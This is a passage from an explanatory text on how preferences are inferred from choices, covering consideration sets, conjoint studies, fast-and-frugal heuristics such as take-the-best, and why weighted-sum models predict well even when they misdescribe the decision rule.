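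(16 × 2) + (120 × 4) + (560 × 8) + (1,820 × 16) = 34,112

where 16, 120, 560 and 1,820 are the numbers of ways to pick one, two, three and four features. Specifying one pattern out of 34,112 takes about 15 bits. Recording 32 yes-or-no answers takes 32 bits, so a pattern that reproduced someone's answers would describe them in less than half the space. Few sets of answers are that orderly. If someone answered by tossing a coin 32 times, the chance that any of the 34,112 patterns would fit perfectly is less than one in 100,000.

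Recording the exceptions to a rule also takes space. If a pattern got six of the 32 answers wrong, roughly the error rate on the new devices, identifying those six would take another 20 bits, bringing the total to 35 bits, more than the raw answers take. With four exceptions, the total would be about 30. The short rule is therefore a good summary of what a participant tended to do, and it is useful because it also applies to the next 32 devices, but it doesn't fully describe her decisions. The hit rate doesn't show whether the exceptions were careless mistakes or preferences that the rule left out.

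### Similar predictions, different advice

The additive and logical models had similar hit rates, but they sometimes made different predictions about what would happen if a device changed. Hauser and colleagues give two examples.

In the first, a manufacturer adds an extra-bright display and raises the price by $50. The additive model, in which the display was the most important feature, predicted an 11% increase in the device's share. The logical rules predicted only 2%. According to those rules, people who insisted on an extra-bright display also tended to reject high prices, so the increase would put off many of the people the display was meant to attract.

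In the second case, a device changes its brand from Garmin to Magellan. Magellan had the higher partworth on average, so the additive model predicted a gain. According to the logical rules, 88% of participants didn't screen on brand, and of the 12% who did, 82% would accept only Garmin. The device would lose up to 10% of all participants and gain about 2%, so its share would fall.

Nobody tested the predictions by changing a real device, so we don't know which model was right. The logical rules predicted the hold-out data better, but those data came from the same questionnaire, and Hauser and colleagues themselves call the two cases anecdotes. The cases still show that two models whose hit rates differ by only one or two percentage points can make substantially different predictions about a new product. For the change of brand, even the direction of the predicted effect differed between the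 models.

### The question format changes the set

Participants in the GPS study considered 4.3 devices on average when they marked the ones they would consider, 7.8 when they had to judge every device, and 10.6 when they marked only the ones they rejected. This is probably because marking a device takes effort, and an unmarked device counts as rejected in the first format but as considered in the third. In terms of Hauser and Wernerfelt's inequality, the questionnaire format determines how much effort it takes to consider another option.

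These differences affect estimates of how many attributes matter. Each feature a pattern requires halves the number of devices that pass, so a pattern of two features admits 8 of the 32 and a pattern of three admits about 4. Someone who inferred the number of required features from the average set size would get 2.9 in the first format, 2.0 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Yet Hauser and colleagues report that the rules did not vary dramatically with the format, and the logical models' advantage held across formats, in both German and American samples, and with both pictures and text. The format seems to affect the size of the set more than the features people screen on.

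People may also form their screening rules while they compare products. Hauser describes an experiment on cars in which participants did several tasks designed to elicit their rules, in varying order. A task predicted their decisions a week or more later much better if they had done another task first. One participant said that comparing features had made them realize "what I actually preferred". An experiment with mobile phones suggested the same. If so, people's early answers about an unfamiliar product are a poor record of the rule they will eventually use, but that rule can be stable once they have formed it.

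### Disliked or never considered?

Researchers can ask people which options they would consider, but most records of behaviour contain only final choices. When someone doesn't choose an option, they may have compared it with others and rejected it, or they may never have looked at it.

Suppose 70% of tenants take flat A and 30% take flat B. Perhaps everyone looked at both and 70% preferred A. A learner using the Bradley–Terry model would assume this and give A a utility 0.85 higher than B's. But the data would look the same if everyone would prefer B and only 30% noticed its listing. If the website moved B to the top of the page, choices would stay the same under the first explanation, but nearly everyone would take B under the second.

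In 2007, Buick tied with Lexus for first place in a ranking of car dependability, but Dzyabura reports that roughly half of American consumers would not consider a Buick. We can learn almost nothing from these consumers' not buying a Buick about how much they value dependability, because they had ruled out the brand before its dependability could affect their choice.

A learner could in principle allow for every possible consideration set and work out which combination of attention and preference best explains the choices. But n options have 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets, which is 1,023 for ten options and more than four billion for 32. Even with unlimited computing power, the learner could not resolve the example of the two flats without an assumption about how attention works, and economists have proposed several.

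Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay assume that removing an option someone hadn't noticed does not change what she notices among the rest. Suppose the tenant picks A when flats A, B and C are available, but picks C when the agent withdraws B. If she had never noticed B, withdrawing it would not have changed her choice. So she must have considered B, and because she picked A over it, she prefers A to B. Without an apparent inconsistency like this one, the assumption alone doesn't let us infer any of her preferences, since she may have considered only the flat she took each time.

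Manzini and Mariotti make stronger assumptions, which let them infer more. In their model, a person notices each option with a fixed probability, regardless of what else is available, and picks the best one she has noticed. Suppose she prefers flat B to flat A but notices B 30% of the time and A 90% of the time. She takes B whenever she notices it, so its share is 30%. She takes A if she notices A and misses B, so its share is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. In the other 7% of cases she takes neither. She therefore chooses A about twice as often as B, although she likes it less. Withdrawing a flat reveals her ranking, because it raises the shares only of flats she likes less: without B, the share of A rises to 90%, but without A, the share of B stays at 30%.

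To use this test, a learner needs data on choices from different sets of options, including times when people chose nothing. If it pools choices from several people, they must all rank the options the same way. The assumption that people notice each option independently is also doubtful, because a tenant who has just found a good flat may stop reading the listings.

Abaluck and Adams use price changes instead of the removal of options. If the tenant considers every flat and cares about rent in the usual way, a £50 rise in her own rent should be as likely to make her move as a £50 fall in the rent of every other flat. If she isn't looking at the market, she will notice the first change and miss the second. The gap between the two responses shows how much attention she was paying. More generally, if people pay full attention, raising the price of A affects demand for B exactly as much as raising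 the price of B affects demand for A. In a laboratory experiment, Abaluck and Adams recovered both preferences and attention from final choices alone. Their method still requires an assumption about which prices attract attention to which options. Other reactions can also look like inattention. For example, a tenant who has followed the market all along may still move out because she resents a rent increase.

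These models mostly describe how attention behaves without explaining why someone would ignore a given option. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice* derives both the consideration set and the mistakes people make within it from their prior beliefs and the effort that attention takes. People don't investigate options that seem unlikely to be worth the effort, and they still make mistakes among the rest because looking closely also takes effort.

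People may also pass over an option because of what they believe about it. A tenant who expects basement flats to be dark won't open their listings, so she will miss a bright one. A learner that sees only her choices might conclude that she dislikes basements. If a friend told her about the bright flat, she might take it without any change in her preferences.

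## Fast-and-frugal heuristics and how often people use them

A tenant who has used short rules to cut 300 listings down to a handful may also use them to make her final choice, instead of weighing rent, commute and light against each other as an additive model assumes. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have argued since the 1990s that much of human reasoning works this way. They call these rules fast-and-frugal heuristics, because such rules need hardly any computation and little information.

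### Take-the-best

The best-known example is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) tested in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* on questions such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. People answer using cues, which are facts that tend to go with a large population. A cue's validity is how often it points to the larger city when the two cities differ on it. For example, when only one of two cities has a football team in the top league, that city is larger 87% of the time.

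Suppose someone in 1996 has to say whether Hamburg or Heidelberg is larger. If she had heard of only one of them, she would pick that one. Since she knows both, she follows three rules:

1. Search: look up the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
2. Stop: end the search at the first cue that is positive for one city and not for the other.
3. Decide: pick the city with the positive value, or guess if no cue sets them apart.

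The most valid cue is whether a city is the national capital, and neither is. The next is whether it has hosted an exposition, which she doesn't know for either city. The third is whether it has a football team in the top league. Hamburg does and Heidelberg doesn't, so she stops and correctly answers Hamburg. She never considers the six remaining cues, such as train connections and universities, so nothing she knows about them could change her answer.

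Take-the-best is a lexicographic rule, like the screening rules that use a second attribute only to break ties on the first. The tenant could use such a rule to choose between her two original flats. She valued the shorter commute most, then the lower rent, then good light. If she adds up these values, she takes flat A, which is cheaper and has better light. If she instead compares the flats on one attribute at a time, in the same order of importance, she takes flat B for its shorter commute and never compares the rents. Predicting her choice therefore requires knowing how she uses the attributes as well as how she ranks them.

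### Questions of fact and questions of taste

The question about Hamburg has a right answer, so researchers can score a rule for accuracy and work out each cue's validity from data on cities before anyone takes part. They have no such standard for which flat a tenant should prefer. Dieckmann, Dippold and Dietrich (2009) point out in *Compensatory versus noncompensatory models for predicting consumer preferences* that researchers who study preferences have to estimate each person's order of attributes as well as the rule she follows.

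Much of the evidence for take-the-best concerns its accuracy on questions of fact. This accuracy doesn't show that people use the rule, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein assumed rather than tested in their 1996 paper. It is even weaker evidence of how people choose flats. But it is relevant to predicting a tenant's choices, because those predictions can also be right or wrong. If a rule that ignores most cues can predict city sizes, a model that ignores most attributes may predict her choices, however she makes them.

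### How accurate one good reason can be

Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people who knew varying amounts about the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and tested them on all 3,403 pairs. Each city had nine cues, plus whether the person had heard of it. Averaged over all levels of knowledge, take-the-best got 65.8% of the pairs right. Multiple regression, which finds the weights that best fit the data, got 65.7%, and tallying, which counts the positive cues for each city, got 65.6%. Take-the-best needed an average of 5.9 pieces of information per pair, while the other methods used all 20.

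Looking up the cues in random order still gave 64.7%, so knowing the right order added only about one percentage point. Two other additive methods did worse, at about 62%, because they sometimes picked a city the person had never heard of over one she knew. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein stopped them from doing so, the two methods matched take-the-best. Take-the-best had beaten them because it made good use of recognition, not because it decided on a single cue.

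In this contest, regression could use the populations of all the cities when it set its weights. A harder test is to fit each method to some cases and apply it to others. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein did this in 1999 with 20 data sets, including one on house prices. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) report the averages in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*:

| Method | Cues used (of 7.7) | Correct on the cases used for fitting | Correct on new cases |
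|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Equal weights | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| One cue at a time, in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was the most accurate method on the cases used to fit it, but its accuracy fell by nine percentage points on new ones. The accuracy of the other three methods fell by four points each.

### Why ignoring information can help

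Gigerenzer and his colleagues explain this result as a trade of bias for variance. Bias is the error a method would make even with unlimited data, because its form is wrong. Variance is the error that arises because a small sample gives somewhat different weights each time. For a numerical prediction,

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

where the noise is whatever no method could predict. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) give the example of a hiatus rule, which treats a customer as lost after, say, nine months without a purchase. Such a rule probably has a high bias, but it has only one number to estimate.

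A conjoint study can illustrate the tradeoff between bias and variance. Suppose good light adds 4 points to a tenant's rating of a flat, and her ratings also have unexplained variation with a standard deviation of 10 points. A learner that leaves out light misses its effect by 4 points every time, so bias gives it a squared error of 16. A learner that estimates the effect from 16 flats in an orthogonal design is right on average, but its standard error is 5 points, so its squared error averages 25, all from variance. Leaving out light therefore gives better predictions, even though the tenant cares about it. With 64 flats, the standard error falls to 2.5 points and the average squared error to about 6, so including light gives better predictions.

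The same reversal happens in real data. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) reanalysed the house prices and found that take-the-best predicted better than regression with 20 cases to learn from, but worse with 100. So a simple model can predict hold-out data better merely because there were few data to fit, and the person's preferences may still be very complex.

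### Heuristics as very strong assumptions

Parpart and colleagues also questioned whether ignoring information is ever the best policy. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a belief about the weights before it sees any data, and then uses the data to adjust that belief. With a very weak prior, the learner's weights are close to those of ordinary regression. The stronger the prior, the less the data change the weights.

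In one of Parpart and colleagues' models, the learner knows in advance whether each cue counts for or against an option, and expects all the weights to be small. As this prior gets stronger, the weights shrink towards zero, but the ratios between them approach one. In the limit, the learner counts every cue equally, which is tallying, however much data it sees. To get take-the-best, they used a prior that suppresses the information in the data about how the cues overlap. For example, league position and recent goals give much the same information about a football team, but someone using take-the-best judges each cue on its own. The learner becomes take-the-best when this prior is infinitely strong and it decides by whichever cue gives the strongest signal.

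Models between regression and the heuristics use all the data but give it less weight than regression does. On each of the 20 data sets, one of these intermediate models did best. The example of light shows why. A learner that expected light to matter by about 4 points in one direction or the other would take 39% of its estimate from the 16 flats. Its squared error would be about 10, compared with 16 for ignoring light and 25 for using the estimate from the flats unchanged. A later paper, *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2022), applies this idea by pulling regression weights towards a heuristic's answer instead of towards zero.

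Parpart and colleagues also conclude that a heuristic might fit someone's behaviour well only because it resembles the more sophisticated strategy she is using. If so, the fact that take-the-best predicts her behaviour well would be poor evidence that she ignores any information.

### When information is costly or time is short

Experiments on questions of fact, reviewed by Dieckmann and colleagues, suggest that people use lexicographic rules mainly when circumstances make it harder to use all the information. In studies by Bröder and by Newell and Shanks, participants had to pay for each piece of information, and lexicographic rules predicted their decisions well. Rieskamp and Hoffrage found the same under time pressure, and Bröder and Schiffer found it when people had to recall the facts from memory. But when participants had more time and could see all the information for free, weighted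 addition usually predicted their decisions better.

The share of people who use such rules is hard to determine even in one experiment. Bröder (2000) compared three descriptions of each participant's choices between options with four attributes: an additive model with free weights, one with equal weights, and one with weights so unequal that no attribute could make up for a more important one. *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference* (Yee, Dahan and colleagues, 2007) reports that Bröder classified 28% of 40 participants as noncompensatory and none as using equal weights. The other 72% did not fit clearly into either group and could include many more take-the-best users or none.

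The effort it takes to get information can change which factors people weigh, and this matters when learning preferences from their behaviour. A tenant choosing a flat may decide on commute and rent alone if she has to phone the agent to ask about natural light. If the website adds photographs, she may start to weigh light against the rent, even though she cares about light as much as before.

### A heuristic for gambles

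Gambles are a question of taste, and economists usually assume that people trade off the size of a prize against its probability. In 2006, Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig proposed the priority heuristic, which involves no such trade-off. For gambles that can only win money, it works like this:

1. Compare the smallest possible gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, take the gamble with the higher one.
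2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of those smallest gains. If they differ by at least ten percentage points, take the gamble where the smallest gain is less likely.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the larger top prize.

Given a choice between £30 for certain and an 80% chance of £40, someone using the heuristic takes the certain £30, because the smallest gains, £30 and nothing, differ by far more than the £4 threshold. If both chances of winning are divided by four, the choice is between a 25% chance of £30 and a 20% chance of £40. The smallest gain is now nothing in both gambles, and its probabilities, 75% and 80%, are too close to decide the choice. The person therefore compares the largest gains and takes the £40 gamble. Many people switch in this way, which they could not do if they were maximizing expected utility.

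In 2008, Glöckner and Betsch tested the heuristic against cumulative prospect theory, a standard model in which people do make trade-offs, including gambles for which the two made different predictions. The heuristic predicted choices well when the two predictions matched and very badly when they differed. Decision times and the way people looked up information also fitted prospect theory better. They suggested that the heuristic had done well in earlier tests because both models made the same predictions for the gambles used.

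### Smartphones

For consumer products, researchers have to find each person's order of attributes before they can test a lexicographic rule. Yee and colleagues developed a fast way to do this for a rule that ranks aspects, which are single levels of an attribute, such as a particular brand. Dieckmann and colleagues illustrate the rule with someone planning a holiday. She prefers any trip to Spain over a trip elsewhere. For other countries, she prefers flying to driving, and if the transport is the same, she prefers France to Italy. Her order of aspects is Spain, plane, France. A rule that ranked whole attributes, whether country or transport came first, could not reproduce her ranking of the six possible trips.

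Yee and colleagues described smartphones by 16 aspects, which a person could rank in about 21 trillion orders. Their algorithm doesn't have to try them all, because the number of mistakes an aspect adds depends on which aspects come before it but not on the order of those earlier aspects. It only has to build up the best order for each of the 65,536 possible subsets.

A rule of this kind is easy to follow but not especially short. Specifying a complete order of the aspects takes about 60 bits if each aspect can count for or against a phone. By comparison, a ranking of 32 phones takes about 118 bits, and the patterns in the GPS study took about 15.

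The participants were 339 students, who ranked either all 32 phones or only the ones they would consider. After an unrelated task, they ranked two new sets of four phones. The lexicographic rule correctly predicted the order of 74.5% of the pairs in the new sets, and the best additive model 74.3% (guessing would give 50%). The lexicographic rule was better at predicting which phone someone would put first, with 59.7% right compared with 54.9% (guessing would give 25%). A less flexible version of the rule, which had to finish with one attribute before starting on the next, correctly predicted only 65.8% of the pairs.

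An additive model with very unequal weights can imitate a lexicographic rule, so Yee and colleagues also tested an additive model in which no partworth could be more than four times another. The lexicographic rule predicted pairs better than this model for 56% of participants and worse for 43%. This is some evidence that many participants had one or two overriding concerns, but far from proof that everyone decides lexicographically.

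### Ski jackets

Dieckmann and colleagues applied the same algorithm to ski jackets and got a different result. Their 142 participants, recruited mainly among students in Regensburg, judged 18 jackets that varied in price, waterproofness and four minor features. Everyone did two tasks in random order, with an unrelated task in between. In the ranking task, they saw all the jackets at once and repeatedly picked their favourite of those left. In the rating task, they saw one jacket at a time and gave it a score from 0 to 100. The researchers fitted both models to 16 jackets, then predicted which jacket each participant preferred in pairs that included at least one of the two left out. They repeated this for all 153 ways of leaving two out.

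| Model | Pairs wrong in ranking | Pairs wrong in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 16.1% | 15.2% |
| Lexicographic | 18.7% | 20.3% |

The additive model did better than the lexicographic model in both tasks, but by a smaller margin in the ranking task. Dieckmann and colleagues had expected the smaller margin, because seeing the jackets side by side makes it easy to compare them one attribute at a time. They suggest the additive model did better than in the smartphone study because their task was easier, with fewer options and only two attributes that mattered much. They also expected expert skiers to have a clearer order of priorities, but the lexicographic model had no significant extra advantage among 27 active ski instructors.

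Participants varied widely around these averages. The lexicographic model predicted better for 50 participants (35%) in the ranking task and for 36 (25%) in the rating task. If each person had a fixed rule, and the models could detect it reliably, all 36 should have been among the 50, but only 16 were. If the two groups were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 13, and an overlap of 16 or more would occur roughly one time in eight. The size of the lexicographic model's advantage or disadvantage for each person was also nearly unrelated across the two tasks (correlation 0.13).

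Dieckmann and colleagues conclude that many people change their strategy with the task. But the classification may be unreliable, since it rests on 18 answers per task and the two models often make the same predictions. Nobody did the same task twice, so the study can't distinguish a change of strategy from noise. Either way, classifying someone as lexicographic from her rankings would barely help in choosing a model for her ratings.

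The weights also carried over imperfectly from ratings to rankings. An additive model fitted to a person's ratings misordered 24.4% of the pairs in their ranking, 8.3 percentage points more than one fitted to the ranking itself. Switching to the lexicographic model had raised the error rate by only 2.6 points, so having data from the right task mattered more for predicting rankings than having the right kind of rule.

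### Learning a person's own rule

Researchers can learn a separate decision rule for each person from their choices, instead of choosing between a lexicographic rule and a weighted sum. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) do this in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, where they study the moral question of which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. Earlier interviews had shown that some people consider whether a patient has any dependents, but not how many, and that others count the attributes in each patient's favour.

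Their model first converts each attribute into a score, using a curve that never reverses direction. The curve may be a straight line, a step at some threshold, or flat if the person ignores the attribute, and its shape may depend on one other attribute. The model then adds up each patient's scores and compares the two patients, for example with the Bradley–Terry formula. If all the curves are straight lines, the model is logistic regression, the standard additive model for such choices.

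Cousins and colleagues tested it on 15 people in one study and 40 in another, fitting a model to 70% of each person's choices and predicting the rest. They also simulated 1,000 choices for each of five invented decision-makers with known rules.

| Model | Study one | Study two | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
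| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model gained four percentage points over logistic regression with simulated people, who used thresholds, but at most one with real people. Either few real people used thresholds, or the thresholds rarely affected which patient they chose.

One participant's model suggests that thresholds can matter even when accuracy hardly changes. Whether a patient had one dependent or none made a big difference to this person, but a second dependent added little. The years of life a patient would gain counted only if the patient had no dependents. Logistic regression captured neither pattern, yet it predicted 76% of this person's choices, compared with 78% for the two-stage model, a gap smaller than the variation between random splits of the data.

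Suppose someone's rule is to add 1.2 utility to a patient with any number of dependents, and she has only compared patients with none, one or two. The best linear fit to her preferences adds 0.6 per dependent. If two patients are otherwise alike and only one has dependents, the linear model and her rule both predict that she will choose that patient. If both have dependents, she is indifferent, so any prediction is right half the time. The two models are therefore equally accurate on these pairs. But if one patient has five dependents and the other has one, the linear model gives a 92% chance that she will choose the patient with five, while her rule gives 50%.

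## Why a weighted sum predicts well even when it is the wrong rule

Logistic regression missed both patterns in the kidney participant's choices, but it predicted almost as many of those choices as the model that captured both patterns. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that this is common. A weighted sum can have the wrong weights, or be the wrong kind of rule, and still agree with the right rule on nearly every choice in a test.

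### Almost any weights will do

In 1974, the psychologists Dawes and Corrigan compared ways of predicting an outcome from several facts, such as a graduate student's grades from test scores and ratings by peers. They put all the facts on a common scale, with higher values always pointing towards the outcome. Then they drew positive weights at random, 10,000 times for each data set, and checked how well the weighted sums predicted. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives the correlations with the true outcomes:

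| Outcome | Human judges | Additive models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings by teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

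On average, random weights did better than the judges in four rows and equalled them in the fifth. Equal weights did better still. The best weights were fitted to the same data they were tested on. When the researchers fitted weights to some students and tested them on others, the fitted weights did worse than equal weights in all three student rows.

An additive model of a judge predicted outcomes better than the judge did. Dawes first explained that the model keeps the judge's sound principles and leaves out the effects of headaches and boredom. He retracted that explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), after seeing how well models with random weights predicted. If random weights predict as well as the judge's own, the model's success is not evidence that its weights reflect what the judge considers most important.

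A weighted sum predicts well for an arithmetic reason, which applies to tastes as well as to questions of fact. If two attributes are uncorrelated, a sum that gives the first twice the weight of the second has a correlation of 0.80 with a sum that does the reverse. Accuracy therefore changes little as the weights move away from the best ones. Psychologists call this a flat maximum. Krieger, Green and Umesh (1998) review two conjoint studies in which market shares predicted from each person's own partworths closely matched those predicted from pooled data.

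The main condition is that raising each attribute changes the value in a known direction, whatever the values of the others. When this holds, a weighted sum can predict well even if the attributes interact, as the ellipses show. Experimenters gave each ellipse the value ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k were scores for its size, shape and greyness. Every term is an interaction, yet a plain sum of the three scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the value. If the scores run from 1 to 7 and all combinations are equally common, a higher score always adds value, and the sum accounts for 94% of the variation. If the scores instead ran from −3 to 3, a higher score would add value to some ellipses and take it from others, and no weighted sum would have any correlation with the value.

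### Twenty-eight pairs

Suppose a person compares options on three yes-or-no attributes in strict order of priority. If we write each option as three digits, starting with the most important attribute and using 1 for yes and 0 for no, the person ranks the eight options, from best to worst, as 111, 110, 101, 100, 011, 010, 001, 000.

Weights of 4, 2 and 1 give these options totals of 7 down to 0, so a weighted sum can reproduce the order exactly. This works because each weight exceeds the sum of the later ones. Such weights become hard to estimate as the number of attributes grows. With 16 yes-or-no attributes, doubling requires a top weight 32,768 times the smallest. Dieckmann and colleagues report that in simulations by Yee and colleagues, when choices were perfectly lexicographic, additive models predicted them less well than a lexicographic model did.

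Now suppose a model gives the three attributes equal weights. The eight options make 28 pairs, and the model ties on six of them because three options have one yes each and three have two. It ranks the other 22 pairs and gets 21 of them right, or 95%. Its only error is on 100 against 011, which compares the top attribute with the other two combined.

The tenant's original choice, between a shorter commute and lower rent with good light, was a pair of this kind. With her partworths of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.7, an additive model also breaks the six ties in the right order. A tenant who adds up these partworths and one who follows a strict order would therefore agree on 27 of the 28 pairs and disagree only about flats A and B.

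In 19 of the 28 pairs, one option dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Any positive weights predict these choices correctly, so these choices don't show how a person combines attributes. The other nine pairs involve a trade-off. Equal weights predict two of these choices correctly and one incorrectly, and score the options equally in the other six. If a test consisted only of choices like the one between flats A and B, the accuracy of equal weights would fall from 95% to zero.

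Equal weights would predict less well in this example if the list of attributes were longer. If a person followed a strict order over ten uncorrelated attributes, an equal-weight model that guessed on ties would be right on only 69% of random pairs, compared with 86% for three attributes. Knowing the direction of every attribute isn't enough to predict well when the true weights are extremely unequal.

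### How correlated attributes hide the rule

The weights matter less when good attributes go together. Take one tenant who counts light double and another who counts quiet double. If both attributes are normally distributed across flats, the correlation between light and quiet determines how often the two tenants agree:

| Correlation between light and quiet | Correlation between the tenants' totals | Pairs of flats they rank the same way |
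|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 88% |
| 0 | 0.80 | 80% |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 67% |
| −0.8 | 0 | 50% |

At −0.8, they agree only half the time, as they would by chance. A learner with data from a city where light flats are also quiet could confuse these tenants and lose little accuracy. Cars have similar regularities. Ding, Gaskin and Hauser (2009) note that cars with large engines tend to be fast and have sporty suspensions, so buyers can ignore some features and still get what they want.

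A weighted sum can also predict badly when attributes are negatively correlated. Suppose three flats are scored out of ten for commute and quiet, and the nearer ones are noisier. The first scores 8 for commute and 2 for quiet, the second 5 and 5, and the third 2 and 8. A tenant who insists on at least 4 for both takes the second flat. No weighted sum of the scores can rank that flat above both others, because equal weights give all three the same total and any other weights favour the first or the third. Multiplying the two scores does rank it first, with 25 against 16 for each of the others. Adding a separate partworth for each score level would also work, if scores below 4 carried a large penalty.

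Johnson, Meyer and Ghose raised this problem for conjoint analysis in 1989, and Green and Srinivasan summarize their argument in *Conjoint Analysis in Marketing*. Products worse than a rival in every respect are unlikely to survive in a market, so a product better on one attribute is likely to be worse on another. With such tradeoffs, an additive model may predict poorly for people who use conjunctive or disjunctive rules.

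Dawes describes a case in which removing dominated options limited how much the choice of weights could matter. In the 1970s, the Denver police adopted a new handgun bullet that researchers had chosen by giving equal weight to stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. Only eight bullets were not dominated on stopping power and harm. As Dawes points out, any weighting rule would have led to one of those eight, though which one still depended on the weights.

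Green and Srinivasan gave two reasons for thinking that the problem is limited. First, Johnson, Meyer and Ghose had themselves found that an additive model with a few selected interactions came close to noncompensatory rules even when the attributes were negatively correlated. Second, the average correlation among t attributes cannot be below −1/(t − 1), because the variance of a sum cannot be negative. For six attributes the limit is −0.2, which is not far from zero.

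That limit is less reassuring if a person cares mainly about two attributes. Suppose that, among the 15 pairs formed by six attributes, low rent and good location had a correlation of −0.9 and the other 14 pairs were uncorrelated. The average correlation would be only −0.06, but a tenant who cared about little besides rent and location would face a hard trade-off in almost every choice. Huber estimates that two or three attributes dominate in a typical conjoint study, which suggests that many people could be in her position.

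Researchers have also tested whether orthogonal surveys, which include dominated products, can predict choices among products that all involve trade-offs. Of the studies Green and Srinivasan review, one found that surveys without dominated products predicted such choices better. Another found that orthogonal surveys did better, and two later studies supported that result. Orthogonal surveys seem to predict these choices well. But the studies compared surveys, so they don't show whether another decision rule would have predicted better than an additive one.

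People may also change their decision rule when trade-offs get harder. *Correlation, Conflict, and Choice* (1993) tested the prediction that people use more information and make more trade-offs when attributes are negatively correlated. If they do, additive models would be most realistic in markets with negatively correlated attributes, which is also where using the wrong rule reduces predictive accuracy most.

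### Predicting a choice and describing how someone made it

In 1960, the psychologist Paul Hoffman called an additive model of a judge a "paramorphic representation". According to Dawes, Hoffman meant that a weighted sum could simulate the judge's conclusions even though the judge never computed one. Einhorn, Kleinmuntz and Kleinmuntz (1979) compared such models with methods that trace the decision process, and Dieckmann and colleagues cite that work for the point that linear models can predict choices made by a quite different process.

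According to Dieckmann and colleagues, several studies that asked people how they decided, or tracked how they looked up information, suggest that only a minority weigh and add all the attributes. But people may misreport how they decided, and the displays that researchers use to track this can change people's strategies.

In *Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes*, Johnson and Meyer (1984) studied people choosing apartments from sets of different sizes. They recorded what people said as they chose, and fitted an additive model to the choices. As they had predicted, both the use of attributes and the fitted weights changed with set size. They had also expected the model to predict less accurately when people stopped making trade-offs, but the data did not support this. A researcher looking only at accuracy would have had no reason to suspect that people were choosing differently.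 The change in weights was a better clue, because a fixed preference shouldn't depend on how many apartments are available.

Researchers can also mistake a simple way of choosing for a complex one. *Formal Models of Informal Processes* (2012) shows that people who reason by analogy can make choices that look like the output of a complex, non-additive utility rule. For example, a tenant might choose flats by their resemblance to one she once liked. Her method is simple, but her choices could seem to involve many interactions between attributes. So a model's good fit is weak evidence of how complex someone's preferences are, whether the model is simple or complex.

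### What noise does to the comparison

Noise in people's answers limits the accuracy of every model and narrows the gap between right and wrong ones. Suppose a model agrees with someone's rule on a share a of pairs, and she follows her rule with probability q, regardless of the pair. The share of her answers that the model predicts is

accuracy = ½ + 2(a − ½)(q − ½)

If she follows her rule 80% of the time, even a perfect model of it scores 80%. An additive model that agrees with the rule on 27 of 28 pairs scores 78%. Noise reduces the gap between them from 3.6 percentage points to 2.1. With 100 test choices, each score has a standard error of about four points, so the wrong model could easily score higher.

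Noise in people's ratings similarly limits how well any model can predict them. Green and Srinivasan cite a review of more than 30 conjoint studies with a median reliability of about 0.75. This figure combines several kinds of reliability, but if it were the correlation between a person's ratings on two occasions, her true utilities would correlate only 0.87 (the square root of 0.75) with her ratings. A model that matched her true utilities as closely as the plain sum matched the truth for ellipses would correlate 0.84 with her ratings.

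Errors in measuring attributes can make a strict rule look like a trade-off. Suppose a tenant accepts only flats that are light enough and quiet enough, but the researcher has only an agent's scores, which are typically off by a point. A flat has a 50% chance of meeting both requirements if it scores exactly the pass mark for light and far above it for quiet, or if it scores about half a point above both pass marks. Extra quiet therefore appears to make up for poorer light, though the tenant never accepts that trade. Dawes drew the boundary between accepted and rejected options for this kind of rule, called conjunctive, and found that as the error grew, the boundary got closer to the straight line of an additive model. He called linear models "lousy models of human judgment" because they fit the data too easily.

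Short questionnaires give simple models a further advantage, through the trade-off between bias and variance. Green and Srinivasan report that adding interactions to a conjoint model often makes its predictions worse. They give a formula for a model's expected squared error, as a share of the variance in the ratings:

expected error = (R²_g − R²_m) + (1 − R²_g)(1 + k/n)

Here R²_m is the share of variance that the model being assessed explains, and R²_g is the share that the most general model explains, both adjusted for the number of parameters. The model being assessed has k parameters, and a person rates n profiles. The first term is the bias, and the second includes the variance.

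Suppose someone rates products with seven yes-or-no attributes, and accounting for interactions between attributes raises the share of variation explained in their ratings from 75% to 80%. The additive model has 8 parameters, and a model that also includes every interaction between two attributes has 29. If the person rates 32 profiles, the expected error is 0.30 for the additive model and 0.38 for the larger one. The larger model predicts better only with more than 84 profiles. The average commercial study in the 1980s used 16, so the additive model would predict better in such studies even though the attributes do interact in this person's ratings.

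### Questions that tell the rules apart

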